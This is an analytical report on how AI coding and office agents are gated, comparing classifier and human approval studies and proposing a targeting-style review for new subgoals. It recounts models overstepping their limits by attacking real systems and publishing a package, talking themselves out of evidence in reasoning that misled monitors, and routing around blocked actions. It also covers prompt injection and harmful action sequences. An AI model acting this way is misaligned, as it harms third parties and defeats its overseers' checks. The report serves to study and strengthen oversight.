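The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions apart from simple lookups, and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by asserting that the user had already agreed. It removed the results because they may include web pages or files that contain hostile instructions. When its engineers tried including both, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions.

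The incidents of the summer make this choice look sensible, since the models often explained away signs in their written reasoning that they were attacking real systems. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that a monitor flagged about 1% of actions when it could read that reasoning and about 50% when it could not. But the choice also deprives the classifier of useful facts. If an agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

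The classifier treats everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user approves it. In practice, it checks for certain kinds of danger, such as destroying data, weakening security, sending information outside trusted systems, or interfering with other people's work. A user can clear many blocks by giving specific permission, which normally covers one action. "You can force-push" does not let the agent overwrite the history of a shared code branch, because the user has not named the branch.

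Users can also set limits in the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to upload code until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent believes conditions have changed. This should help with the fading instructions seen in the Mythos 5 replays, because the classifier rereads the conversation at every check. However, the limit can be lost if the program shortens a long conversation and drops the message that stated it. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a formal rule.

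After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. Unattended runs used to end at this limit, but now the agent keeps working without running the blocked action. A few false alarms therefore no longer end a long job, but an agent that keeps trying also has more chances to find a way around the gate.

An agent may also pass part of its task to a helper agent. The main agent's instruction looks to the helper like a request from the user, so a harmful subgoal could seem authorized. The classifier therefore checks the assignment before the helper starts, then the helper's actions and final report.

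### What the classifier misses

Anthropic published its first measurements in March. The classifier first runs a fast yes-or-no filter that leans toward blocking, then a slower check that reasons about the flagged actions.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions wrongly blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
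| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check avoids about 810 false alarms in every 10,000 actions but lets more dangerous actions through. Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct blocks. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then among 10,000 actions the classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and wrongly block about 40 safe ones. These false alarms are a good reason to let the agent continue after a block.

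The 17% figure is the most relevant here because it covers overeager actions, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite a branch's history. Anthropic had not found a fix that solved more problems than it caused.

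An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested this weakness harder. It gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the permitted targets or acceptable risk were not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorized. Some never reached the classifier because Claude Code automatically allows edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all the actions. When the usual cleanup command was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying files instead, with the same effect. Among the 160 actions it did examine, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

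Ji and colleagues chose deliberately ambiguous tasks, so their figures do not contradict Anthropic's or measure an everyday error rate. They also tested an early version, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and rules. Their results are still worrying for gates meant to stop unplanned actions, because an agent's authority is ambiguous when it invents a subgoal.

### What people miss

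Anthropic's main argument for making auto mode the default was that human reviewers do worse than auto mode. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew it was a coding study but did not know which behavior the researchers were examining. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

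| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 of the commands, or 89.6%. Adding these human reviewers to the classifier would therefore have achieved almost nothing.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue (inattention after many requests). But fatigue cannot be the main reason testers blocked so few dangerous commands, since they approved about 83% of them even near the start. Many may not have understood the commands or cared much about damage in an artificial environment.

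The second possibility makes it hard to apply the figure to developers working on their own projects. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably suits a classifier better than the ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues used. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this study, so the comparison covers only how well a reviewer catches dangerous commands, not how well it lets safe ones through. The company was also reporting on its own product while announcing a change that would expand the product's use. Responding in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to confirm every few steps does not work but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

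The pattern is similar in ordinary use. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most requests are for safe commands, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The higher rejection rate for plans does suggest that people engage more when asked about the direction of the work, though many rejections presumably concern the plan's quality and not its safety. Users also avoid requests altogether, starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off.

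Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### An independent comparison

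*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found people much more attentive. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The agent offered, for example, to add $12 travel insurance to a trip, read private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet.

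| | Participant approves every action | Model screens actions first | Participant sets rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests during the day | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

These participants read plain descriptions of a few everyday actions, more than a third of which went beyond the task, whereas Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among many routine ones. The difference suggests the wording and number of requests matter a good deal, but the studies differ in too many ways to separate the causes.

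The standing rules were surprisingly ineffective. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, which only postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them. The rules blocked reliably fewer of these actions than reviewing each action individually. The difference between the rules and the screening model was less certain after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

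The screening model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. These approvals were not necessarily all mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not require it, even if the participant was glad to have the insurance and may simply have extended the mandate by approving it. That explanation is less plausible for participants who approved deleting a file they would have wanted to keep. The approval rate does not distinguish between these cases.

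*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how fatigue might affect the best number of requests to send a reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of requests, called the capacity, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 50% at the 50th request and reaches the minimum at the 65th. Turan applied the model to 125 difficult actions that a guard program had scored for risk. Sending all of them to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through.

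The result follows from the assumed decline, so it does not measure how quickly real people tire, but it does show why more oversight can make a system less safe. Reviewing each harmless request leaves less attention for a dangerous one, and an attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests first. Anthropic's figures support the direction of the decline, but its testers began at 17%, far from the perfect reliability in Turan's model.

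### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system called Auto-review, released in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox and has to ask before acting outside it. With Auto-review, a second agent answers most of these requests.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reading and editing in the project folder | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and other actions that already need approval |
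| Agent's visible messages | Hidden from the reviewer | Shown |
| Results of earlier actions | Hidden from the reviewer | Shown when relevant |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

The companies have made opposite choices about what the reviewer should see. OpenAI's reviewer can use the results of earlier actions to check where a job number came from, but those results and the agent's messages could mislead it. No public test compares the two choices under the same conditions.

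In an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. On invented cases of overeager behavior, Auto-review correctly refused 90.3%. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers found ways to mislead it, and that it does not review actions inside the sandbox, even harmful ones.

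According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, an agent whose action is refused receives instructions not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, and to find a substantially safer alternative or ask the user. This is close to the distinction Salerno and colleagues want between rejecting an action and rejecting an approach. A user can overrule a refusal for only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse the retry.

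### Harmful sequences of harmless actions

A gate that judges each action separately can approve every step of a sequence it would have refused as a whole. Tallam gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential document and later sends a message to someone outside the company. The agent may have permission for both, but together they could leak the document. Most authorization software can't connect the two actions because it decides each request without any memory of the previous ones.

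Some of the steps Mythos 5 took on its route to the PyPI package were ordinary in themselves, such as opening an email account and registering with a package service. They became alarming because of where they led. A reviewer who saw only the email registration would have had little reason to refuse it.

The sequence gives a gate several chances, since blocking any necessary step can prevent the harm. When OpenAI tested its reviewer on difficult sequences, it refused at least one action in 96.1% of them. This approach works as long as one of the steps looks suspicious enough and comes before the damage. Once an action has reached an outside system, a refusal can no longer prevent its effects, and the program has to try to reverse them.

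Claude Code's classifier gets the agent's earlier actions as input, so it can recognize an agent that writes a harmful script and then runs it. But the input omits which files the agent has only read and what was in them, so the classifier may have to evaluate an outgoing message with no record that the agent has just opened a confidential document. Its rules about sensitive data and untrusted destinations partly make up for this.

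Tallam proposes using a record of the session to change later permissions, so that reading a confidential file would remove the agent's right to send messages outside. He would also have software review the agent's whole plan before the first step. This review would help with sequences the agent intends from the start, but much less with Mythos 5, whose subgoals emerged along the way, unless the gate reviewed the plan again whenever it changed.

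### Who should decide

The strongest reason to ask a person is that only the principal can extend the mandate. A classifier can estimate whether the woman would pay $450 for dinner, but it cannot agree to the price on her behalf. She may also know things no program can access, such as that her father reads email sent to the address on the booking. Her authority covers a higher price, but her approval would not make it acceptable to cancel a stranger's reservation.

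Human approval also leaves someone accountable. Several of the companies in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck 2026, published by Anthropic) use automated review by a classifier for most work but keep some decisions for people. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action by hand when Claude Code works on live infrastructure, because "you're still responsible for what happens." A manager at Garner Health does not let the classifier approve emails or messages to other people. Accountability means less, though, when a person approves dozens of requests without reading them, because the organization can name who approved an action but that person used little judgment.

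Automated review is better suited to large volumes because a classifier can check every action at any hour. It is fairly consistent on clear cases but less so on hard ones. When Yan had a model sort tools by their consequences ten times each, it labeled ten clear tools the same way every time but gave varying labels for the actions of five out of ten difficult ones. A weakness in a widely used classifier also affects all its users at once.

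The evidence favors having software screen routine actions and sending people only a small number of requests, which explain the consequences in plain language and involve a real choice about the mandate. Choosing which requests to send is still an unsolved problem. Classifiers do well on clearly dangerous commands, but Ji and colleagues found that when the danger depends on what the user would have wanted, the classifier usually let the action through, so the principal never got to decide.

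Some protection therefore has to come from limiting the harm a mistaken approval can cause. Willison gives the example of project instructions that tell an agent to run a malicious tool that looks like an ordinary setup step before its tests. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch this, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

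## A targeting-style review for new subgoals

Automated reviewers are fairly good at catching clearly dangerous commands, but they often misjudge whether a principal would have wanted an unfamiliar step. Military staff divide a similar judgment into parts when they review an unplanned target. An agent could go through a similar review whenever it adopts a subgoal nobody foresaw. The version below is original to this report and untested.

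*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes a case that suits a targeting-style review. An agent has to rebook an employee's trip because a supplier has moved a meeting. It may hold a seat on another domestic flight if the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200, but a person has to approve anything beyond that.

Suppose the meeting is tomorrow and every suitable flight is full. The company's group booking on one of them includes a seat for a colleague who seems to have dropped out. The agent adopts a new subgoal of putting the traveler's name on that seat. If the colleague is still going, she may not find out that she has lost her seat until she reaches the airport.

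### The parts of the review

| Part | Military function | Agent counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved plan | Names the targets a commander has approved | A written mandate with goals, limits and reasons to stop | A target list names objects, but a mandate mostly describes a result |
| No-strike list | Keeps protected objects out of the ordinary process | A list of systems, data and actions that are off limits | The harm often depends on what an action contains, such as a false police tip |
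| Positive identification | Confirms what a target is | Confirms what a thing is, whose it is and whether the agent may use it | An attacker does not need the owner's permission |
| Harm estimate | Forecasts harm to civilians and their property | Forecasts lost data, money, time or privacy for anyone affected | Software has no equivalent of blast data |
| Less harmful option | Finds a smaller weapon, a safer angle or another target | Finds a smaller or reversible change, or another route to the goal | An agent can often prepare a change without making it |
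| Engagement authority | Sends riskier attacks to more senior commanders | Sends riskier subgoals to whoever can accept the risk | A senior manager cannot consent on behalf of a stranger |
| Cancellation | Stops an attack when the facts change | Checks the facts just before acting and lets the agent give up | People can reverse some software actions afterward, but no attack |
| Assessment afterward | Compares the result with the forecast | Does the same, using system records | The records can be nearly complete, but the agent's own account may be wrong |

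The plan is the hardest part of targeting review to apply to AI agents. Military staff can look up a target on a list, but an instruction like "rebook the trip" doesn't specify the steps. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that the principal write down four things before the agent starts: the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, the values to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions for handing a decision back to a person.

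One of their examples shows why the values are needed. A research leader's agent declines meetings that clash with earlier commitments. Each refusal is sensible, but students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent mostly turns away the people she is supposed to supervise. Checking each refusal against a list of permitted steps would not reveal the pattern.

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) would add stop conditions, such as a deadline or a maximum number of attempts, because agents without them often keep going when they should give up. It also sorts actions into three tiers. In its hospital example, an agent may read a patient's chart on its own and draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but it may never sign a discharge order.

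The prohibited tier is stricter than a no-strike list, because commanders can ask to have a site removed from the list but no instruction can authorize a prohibited action. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) recommends that, where feasible, the most important prohibitions be enforced by something other than the agent's own interpretation. For example, an agent without a password for the payroll system can't use that system, even if it decides the prohibition doesn't apply.

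The harm estimate will be rougher than a military one, since nobody has good data on the usual effects of changing a name in a booking system. A rough scale may be enough, because the estimate mainly determines who decides whether the agent may pursue the subgoal.

| Expected harm, including the harm if the agent is mistaken | Who can approve |
|---|---|
| Negligible and easy to undo | The agent, within its mandate |
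| A limited cost to the principal | The principal, or a rule the principal set earlier |
| A serious or lasting cost to the principal's organization | The person responsible for whatever is at risk |
| More than trivial harm to somebody else | The principal and the person who would bear the harm |

### The procedure

The review starts when a subgoal would involve changing something outside the agent's own workspace, contacting a new person or system, or obtaining money, an account or a password. Looking up a train timetable would not trigger it. A separate program reviews the subgoal and refers some decisions to people.

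1. The agent states the subgoal, why the task needs it, which actions it involves and whom they could affect.
2. The reviewer checks the prohibited list. If the subgoal is on it, the agent drops the subgoal, along with any variation that would have the same effect.
3. The reviewer compares the subgoal with the mandate. If the principal has already approved this kind of step and the conditions still hold, the subgoal matches the plan and goes to step 9. If the principal would clearly refuse, the agent drops it.
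4. If the subgoal would change the task itself, for example by moving the meeting, and the decision can wait, the reviewer sends it back to the principal for planning.
5. The reviewer verifies what the agent would be acting on, who owns it and whether the agent has permission. It uses records, not the agent's account. While the answer is unclear, the reviewer holds the subgoal and the agent may only gather information. If the evidence does not arrive in time, the agent drops the subgoal.
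6. The reviewer estimates the harm to everyone affected, including the harm if step 5 produced the wrong answer.
7. The agent looks for a less harmful way to get a similar result. If it finds one, the review starts again with that option.
8. The reviewer sends the request to whoever can accept this level of harm. That person approves it, narrows it or refuses.
9. Just before the action, the reviewer checks the facts again and blocks the action if they have changed. The agent can abandon the task at any point without penalty.
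10. Afterward, the reviewer compares the result with the estimate, and the principal corrects the mandate or the prohibited list if necessary.

In the travel case, the subgoal of using the colleague's seat passes steps 2 to 4, because nothing prohibits the change, the mandate does not settle it and the meeting is too soon for the agent to wait. At step 5, the booking still lists the colleague as a passenger, and the only sign that she has dropped out is a declined calendar invitation. The reviewer therefore holds the subgoal while the agent messages her. Meanwhile, the agent finds a train that arrives in time. Taking the train is also a new subgoal, but it affects only the traveler and the company, so one short question to the traveler's manager settles it.

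Software can do most of this review in seconds. Usually only steps 4 and 8 need a person, so reviewers should get few enough requests to read each one properly. Waiting is also easier than in war because most office tasks can wait an hour. The reviewer should not accept a deadline the agent set for itself.

The check in step 9 has to come immediately before the action. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a single turn between a scope reminder and the action cut the reminder's success rate from 90% to 55%.

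### Delegation envelopes

Commanders settle beforehand which attacks their subordinates may approve. Armesto and Kolb offer a formal counterpart in their definition of the delegation envelope. In slightly simplified notation, the basic version is

D = { a in A : σ(a) and ε(a) and π(a) and ι(a) }

Here A is the set of actions available to the agent, and an action a belongs to the envelope D only if it meets four conditions:

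- σ(a): the action fits what the principal asked for
- ε(a): it rests on evidence that the agent may use
- π(a): it follows a permitted method
- ι(a): the agent has the authority to take it

The agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks when it reaches the boundary, and outside it either refers the decision to someone with more authority or does nothing.

An agent can rarely be certain that all four conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb also define a probabilistic version:

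D = { a in A : P[σ(a) and ε(a) and π(a) and ι(a), given h and K] ≥ α(R(a)) }

In this version, h is the history of the task so far, K is the written terms of the delegation, and R(a) is the severity score of action a. The function α sets the required probability, which never falls as severity rises.

If the travel agent is 97% sure of each of the four conditions and the uncertainties are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. If the company requires 80% for holding a seat and 95% for buying a ticket, the agent may hold the seat but has to ask before buying. The company could also set the threshold above 100% for the most severe actions, so that the agent could never take them by itself.

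Engagement authority also depends on severity. As the expected harm rises, armed forces require a more senior approver, while the envelope requires more confidence before the agent may act alone. The review needs the envelope to determine whether the agent has to ask for approval, and the table of harm levels to determine whom it asks.

The envelope is also stricter than one reading of the law of war. Under Schmitt and Schauss's first formula, a valuable enough target can justify attacking on weaker evidence. The envelope's evidence threshold depends only on the severity of the action, so an agent cannot lower it by arguing that the task is important. This is an advantage for civilian use because an agent in the middle of a task is likely to overrate the task's importance.

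The definition's main weakness is that someone has to estimate the probability. If the agent does this itself, when it misjudges the situation it also misjudges its authority. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that such estimates can be badly calibrated or gamed. Their paper is conceptual and reports no tests, and both are executives at a company that develops agent systems. They propose useful measures for future tests, including the share of unauthorized actions an agent takes without asking and the share of tasks it refers to a person unnecessarily.

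Armesto and Kolb add a condition on the whole sequence of steps, including their order and cumulative risk, to catch steps that are harmless individually but harmful together. A company may let an employee both draft and approve payments, but not draft and approve the same one. Similarly, the reviewer in step 6 should consider the subgoals the agent has already pursued as well as the latest one.

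Agents also pass work to other agents. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes that authority should narrow at each handover, much as a commander can delegate only part of the authority they hold. If the travel agent assigned the seat change to a booking agent, the booking agent would get no power that the travel agent lacked. Ibrahim and Li also attach conditions to a delegation and check them at each request. For example, an employee could let an agent read her mailbox only while it is operating inside the company's network. An approval could then lapse once the facts behind it change, which would help with step 9.

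### When an agent misreads the evidence

Step 5 is probably the most likely to fail. In last summer's hacking incidents, the models had plenty of evidence that they were attacking real systems, and gathering more evidence did not necessarily help.

The internal research model made the most serious attempt to check whether the internet it had reached was real, spending about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on the question after losing its target. A security certificate exactly matched the genuine one, but the model took an unusually fast reply as a sign of a simulation. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, and it reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence to a fresh copy of the model, which judged that 66% of it pointed to the real internet, compared with only 31% for the original.

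The strike team in Kabul made a similar mistake. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), the people involved believed the car was an imminent threat, mainly because of how they interpreted the intelligence and the car's movements. An earlier warning shaped how they interpreted the driver's errands, much as a prompt that ruled out the real internet shaped how Mythos 5 interpreted signs of it. Anthropic reported in July that the model took the 2026 date on the systems it reached as proof that somebody had staged them. When real security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

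Being further into the task seems to have made Mythos 5 less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Researchers paused its run at various points and asked about this possibility. The model acknowledged it up to 88% of the time shortly after committing to publish the package, but only about 15% of the time about 180 actions later.

The strike team believed that people could die if it waited, whereas Mythos 5 risked only failing an exercise, so a rule requiring it to wait would have had a much smaller downside. The model's stated beliefs were also less clearly sincere. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Kabul is also a single case. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* recounts that Lieutenant General Said, who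 investigated the strike, called it "very unique" and warned against extrapolating from it even to other drone strikes.

His proposal to place a "red team" alongside the people conducting a strike, to challenge their assumptions, is still useful (Army Times, *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, 2021). The software equivalent would be a reviewer that sees the raw evidence but not the agent's interpretation, because Mythos 5's reasoning misled monitors that could read it.

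Asking the agent to reconsider is a poor substitute for such a review. When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it switched to claiming that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

A fresh reviewer can also be wrong, especially when the evidence is mixed, so it would help to have the reviewer answer an easier question, whether the principal or the system's owner has put the system in scope. Until one of them has, the agent could presume that the system is off limits, much as attackers in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian. Opus 4.7 assumed that a real company was part of the exercise because the exercise network could reach it and it shared a name with the fictional target, but neither fact is evidence of permission. Under this rule, Mythos 5 would not have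 had to work out whether PyPI was real. Nobody had told it that it could publish there, so it would have had to ask, even though publishing the package may have been the exercise's intended solution.

The agent also needs an acceptable way to fail. In some replays, researchers gave the internal research model only unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. It never attacked the real targets, but it always began searching for simulated ones. Each new target would need its own review, and each review is another chance for a mistake. A reviewer that has refused several related subgoals should therefore offer to end the task.

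### Harm to bystanders

The proportionality rule in the law of war lets an attacker accept some civilian deaths, but a civilian principal usually has no comparable power. A company may not let its agent delete a stranger's files just because meeting a deadline is worth more to the company than the files are to the stranger. If developers copied the rule, they would give agents an excuse for harm that the law forbids their principals to cause.

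The best reply is to borrow targeting law's procedure but not the amount of harm it permits. The principal can weigh costs to itself, such as a higher fare. If a subgoal would cause more than trivial harm to anyone else, the review requires that person's consent, however much the principal would gain. The duty to take precautions transfers more easily, because it requires the agent to look for a less harmful option even when the original one is permissible.

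Some balancing is unavoidable. Every email takes somebody's time, and a traveler who books the last seat on a flight keeps it from the next customer. People accept these effects as part of ordinary life, so the mandate can cover them. The difficult cases are in between, such as an agent that asks 200 companies for a quote when the principal intends to buy from one. In these cases, the review would depend on the principal's judgment of what is reasonable, much as the military test depends on a commander's.

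Approval from someone senior does not solve the problem. Armesto and Kolb point out that "authorized" in their definition means only that an action complies with the institution's policy, and a harmful policy can authorize harmful actions. The reply therefore succeeds, but it removes the rule that lawyers would probably consider most central to targeting law and keeps mainly the staff work around it.

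### Punishment and responsibility

A court can imprison a commander who orders an unlawful attack, but nobody can punish an agent comparably. A review modeled on military practice might therefore lack the threat that makes people take military reviews seriously.

But people are responsible for the agent, and the review can identify them. Baum and colleagues argue that a principal must answer for what an agent does even without being at fault, because the principal could have taken precautions earlier. Answering means explaining and justifying the choices made about precautions to the people affected, which is different from accepting blame. They also distinguish failures in writing the limits, in turning them into software, in making the agent comply and in inspecting the results. Different people may be responsible for each. Dividing responsibility this way is fairer than blaming only the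 user, who may have been unable to know that a vendor's model ignores instructions after a few turns.

Courts are beginning to deal with similar questions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The paper argues that companies cannot use agents' unpredictability as an excuse, because the general kind of harm is now foreseeable. It is still unsettled whether companies should be liable even when they took reasonable care. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The allegations include the Hugging Face attack.

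Military practice also depends on punishment less than the objection assumes. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that Said found no individual's conduct in the Kabul case amounted to criminal negligence and described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. The Pentagon left the chain of command to assess accountability. Better information and a colleague assigned to raise doubts could have helped that team whether or not its members feared a trial.

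Unlike armies, developers can also retrain the agent after an incident, but their reason to do so has to come from liability, regulation or customers.

### An agent that judges its own case

Because the agent describes its own subgoal in step 1, it could get an easier review by calling the seat change "correcting an outdated passenger list" instead of "taking a colleague's seat". This could happen without dishonesty, since an agent that sincerely misreads the evidence will also write a misleading description. The special operations unit in Syria reportedly gained a similar advantage by describing most of its strikes as self-defense.

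The procedure can reduce this risk by giving the agent's description little weight. The agent's actions should trigger the review, so changing a name on a booking leads to the same review whatever the agent calls it. This also covers subgoals the agent has adopted but not detected. Cuneo and colleagues recommend keeping the agent's account separate from the official record of what it did, and recording both the actions it attempted and those that took effect. A supervisor could then look for repeated mismatches between the account and the record, or for an agent that claims an exception unusually often.

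Making the lenient route less useful would also help. Software agents seldom face emergencies like those that justify the military's self-defense route, and when they do, they can usually contain the problem without making permanent changes. Armesto and Kolb describe a security agent that may isolate a compromised computer but may not delete its data. If emergency authority covered only such temporary measures, an agent would gain little by exaggerating an emergency. Even this authority needs limits, because isolating a hospital's server could still hurt patients.

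These measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because a reviewer still has to judge what an action means. In the test by Ji and colleagues, Claude Code's classifier often misjudged this, even without the agent's explanations to mislead it. A second reviewer based on the same model might make many of the same mistakes.

### Implied authority

The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, may be a better source of lessons than the law of war. It already covers employees, brokers and lawyers who have to take steps that their instructions don't list. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, an agent's authority includes acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Lawyers call this implied authority.

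Implied authority fits the dinner example from the beginning of this report well. Someone who agrees to book a restaurant has implied authority to look up a bus timetable but not to cancel a stranger's reservation, because no reasonable person would take the request to include that. Agency law also avoids the difficulty about bystanders, because human agents who wrong a third party are generally liable themselves, even when following the principal's instructions.

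This objection is correct about how to decide whether an unlisted step falls within the mandate. Step 3 should use implied authority as its test, since targeting law has no test as suitable. Baum and colleagues suggest how to make the test more specific. Many permissions and limits come with a person's role, so an agent working for a researcher could assume that it may decline unsolicited media requests but may not circulate unpublished work.

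The best argument for the targeting model is that implied authority sets a standard but no procedure. It does not specify who should check the agent's understanding, how much evidence is enough, when to ask someone more senior, or when to check the facts again. Courts usually apply it after something has gone wrong. This works tolerably well for human agents, who learn what their employers expect through training and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that principals cannot rely on these channels with an AI agent, so they have to state more of their expectations in advance.

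The test also requires the agent's understanding to be reasonable, and in the summer's incidents the models' understanding often wasn't. Opus 4.7 could have argued that attacking a company with the right name was incidental to its task. A reviewer applying implied authority would still have needed to ask who had given the model permission, and to hold the attack until someone answered.

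## One task under all three approaches

An agent has to finish a data job this afternoon, but the company's shared storage is full. Finishing on time is worth 10 units to the team that assigned the job. The numbers are illustrative, and a unit can be any measure of value the company uses.

| Option | Value to the agent's team | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Delete another team's old snapshots | 10 | 20 |
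| Compress the agent's own files | 7 | 0 |
| Ask for space and wait | 8 | 0 |

A snapshot is a saved copy of data from one moment. The other team probably has newer copies, but there is a 5% chance that the agent would destroy the only copy of something worth 400 units, so the expected harm is 0.05 × 400 = 20 units. Compression slows the job, so the agent produces less by the deadline. Asking delays the job by four hours, and each hour of delay loses half a unit.

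For the company as a whole, deletion is the worst option, with an expected result of 10 − 20 = −10. But 19 times out of 20 it does no harm and gives the agent's team the best result, so an agent could delete snapshots for weeks and look very effective.

### A penalty on expected harm

Suppose the designers subtract a penalty from the agent's reward equal to a weight, w, times the expected harm. Leaving aside the option of asking, the agent compares 10 − 20w for deletion with 7 for compression, and chooses deletion if w is below 0.15. A designer who thought harm to another team mattered as much as reward would set w at 1, and the agent would choose compression because it scores 7 and deletion scores −10.

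That margin depends on the risk estimate. An agent that notices the snapshots' old dates and puts the risk at 0.5% expects a harm of 2, so it deletes them at any weight below 1.5. At a weight of 1, deletion now scores 8. A weight of 2 would correct the mistake, but it would also rule out many useful steps whose modest harm other teams would accept. The example also favors penalties by measuring the other team's loss directly, which attainable utility preservation does not do.

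Adjusting the weight automatically, as Overman and Bayati do, might help only after a loss. Suppose the weight starts at 0.10, the step size is 0.1 and the user accepts a 1% rate of harm. Each harmless deletion lowers the weight by 0.001. Destroying an only copy raises it by 0.099, which is usually enough to pass 0.15 and end the deletions, but by then the company has lost 400 units.

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested a penalty for harm to an absent team. Two agents with separate tasks shared a code repository, and the reviewer who normally approved their changes to each other's files had stopped responding. An agent often edited its own files to help the other, and some of these favors broke a service that a third team relied on. Penalizing that harm reduced the share of favors that were harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%. A safe alternative existed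 every time, so the remaining harm was avoidable. Heavier penalties may not solve this. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) varied the weight on penalties up to 20 times its original level, and its appendix reports that the search for reward kept adapting to the remaining loopholes.

### Approval of each action

Now suppose there is no penalty and the agent asks to delete the snapshots. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, human testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. If those rates applied here, the expected harm would fall from 20 to about 17.3 with a human reviewer and to 2.2 with the classifier.

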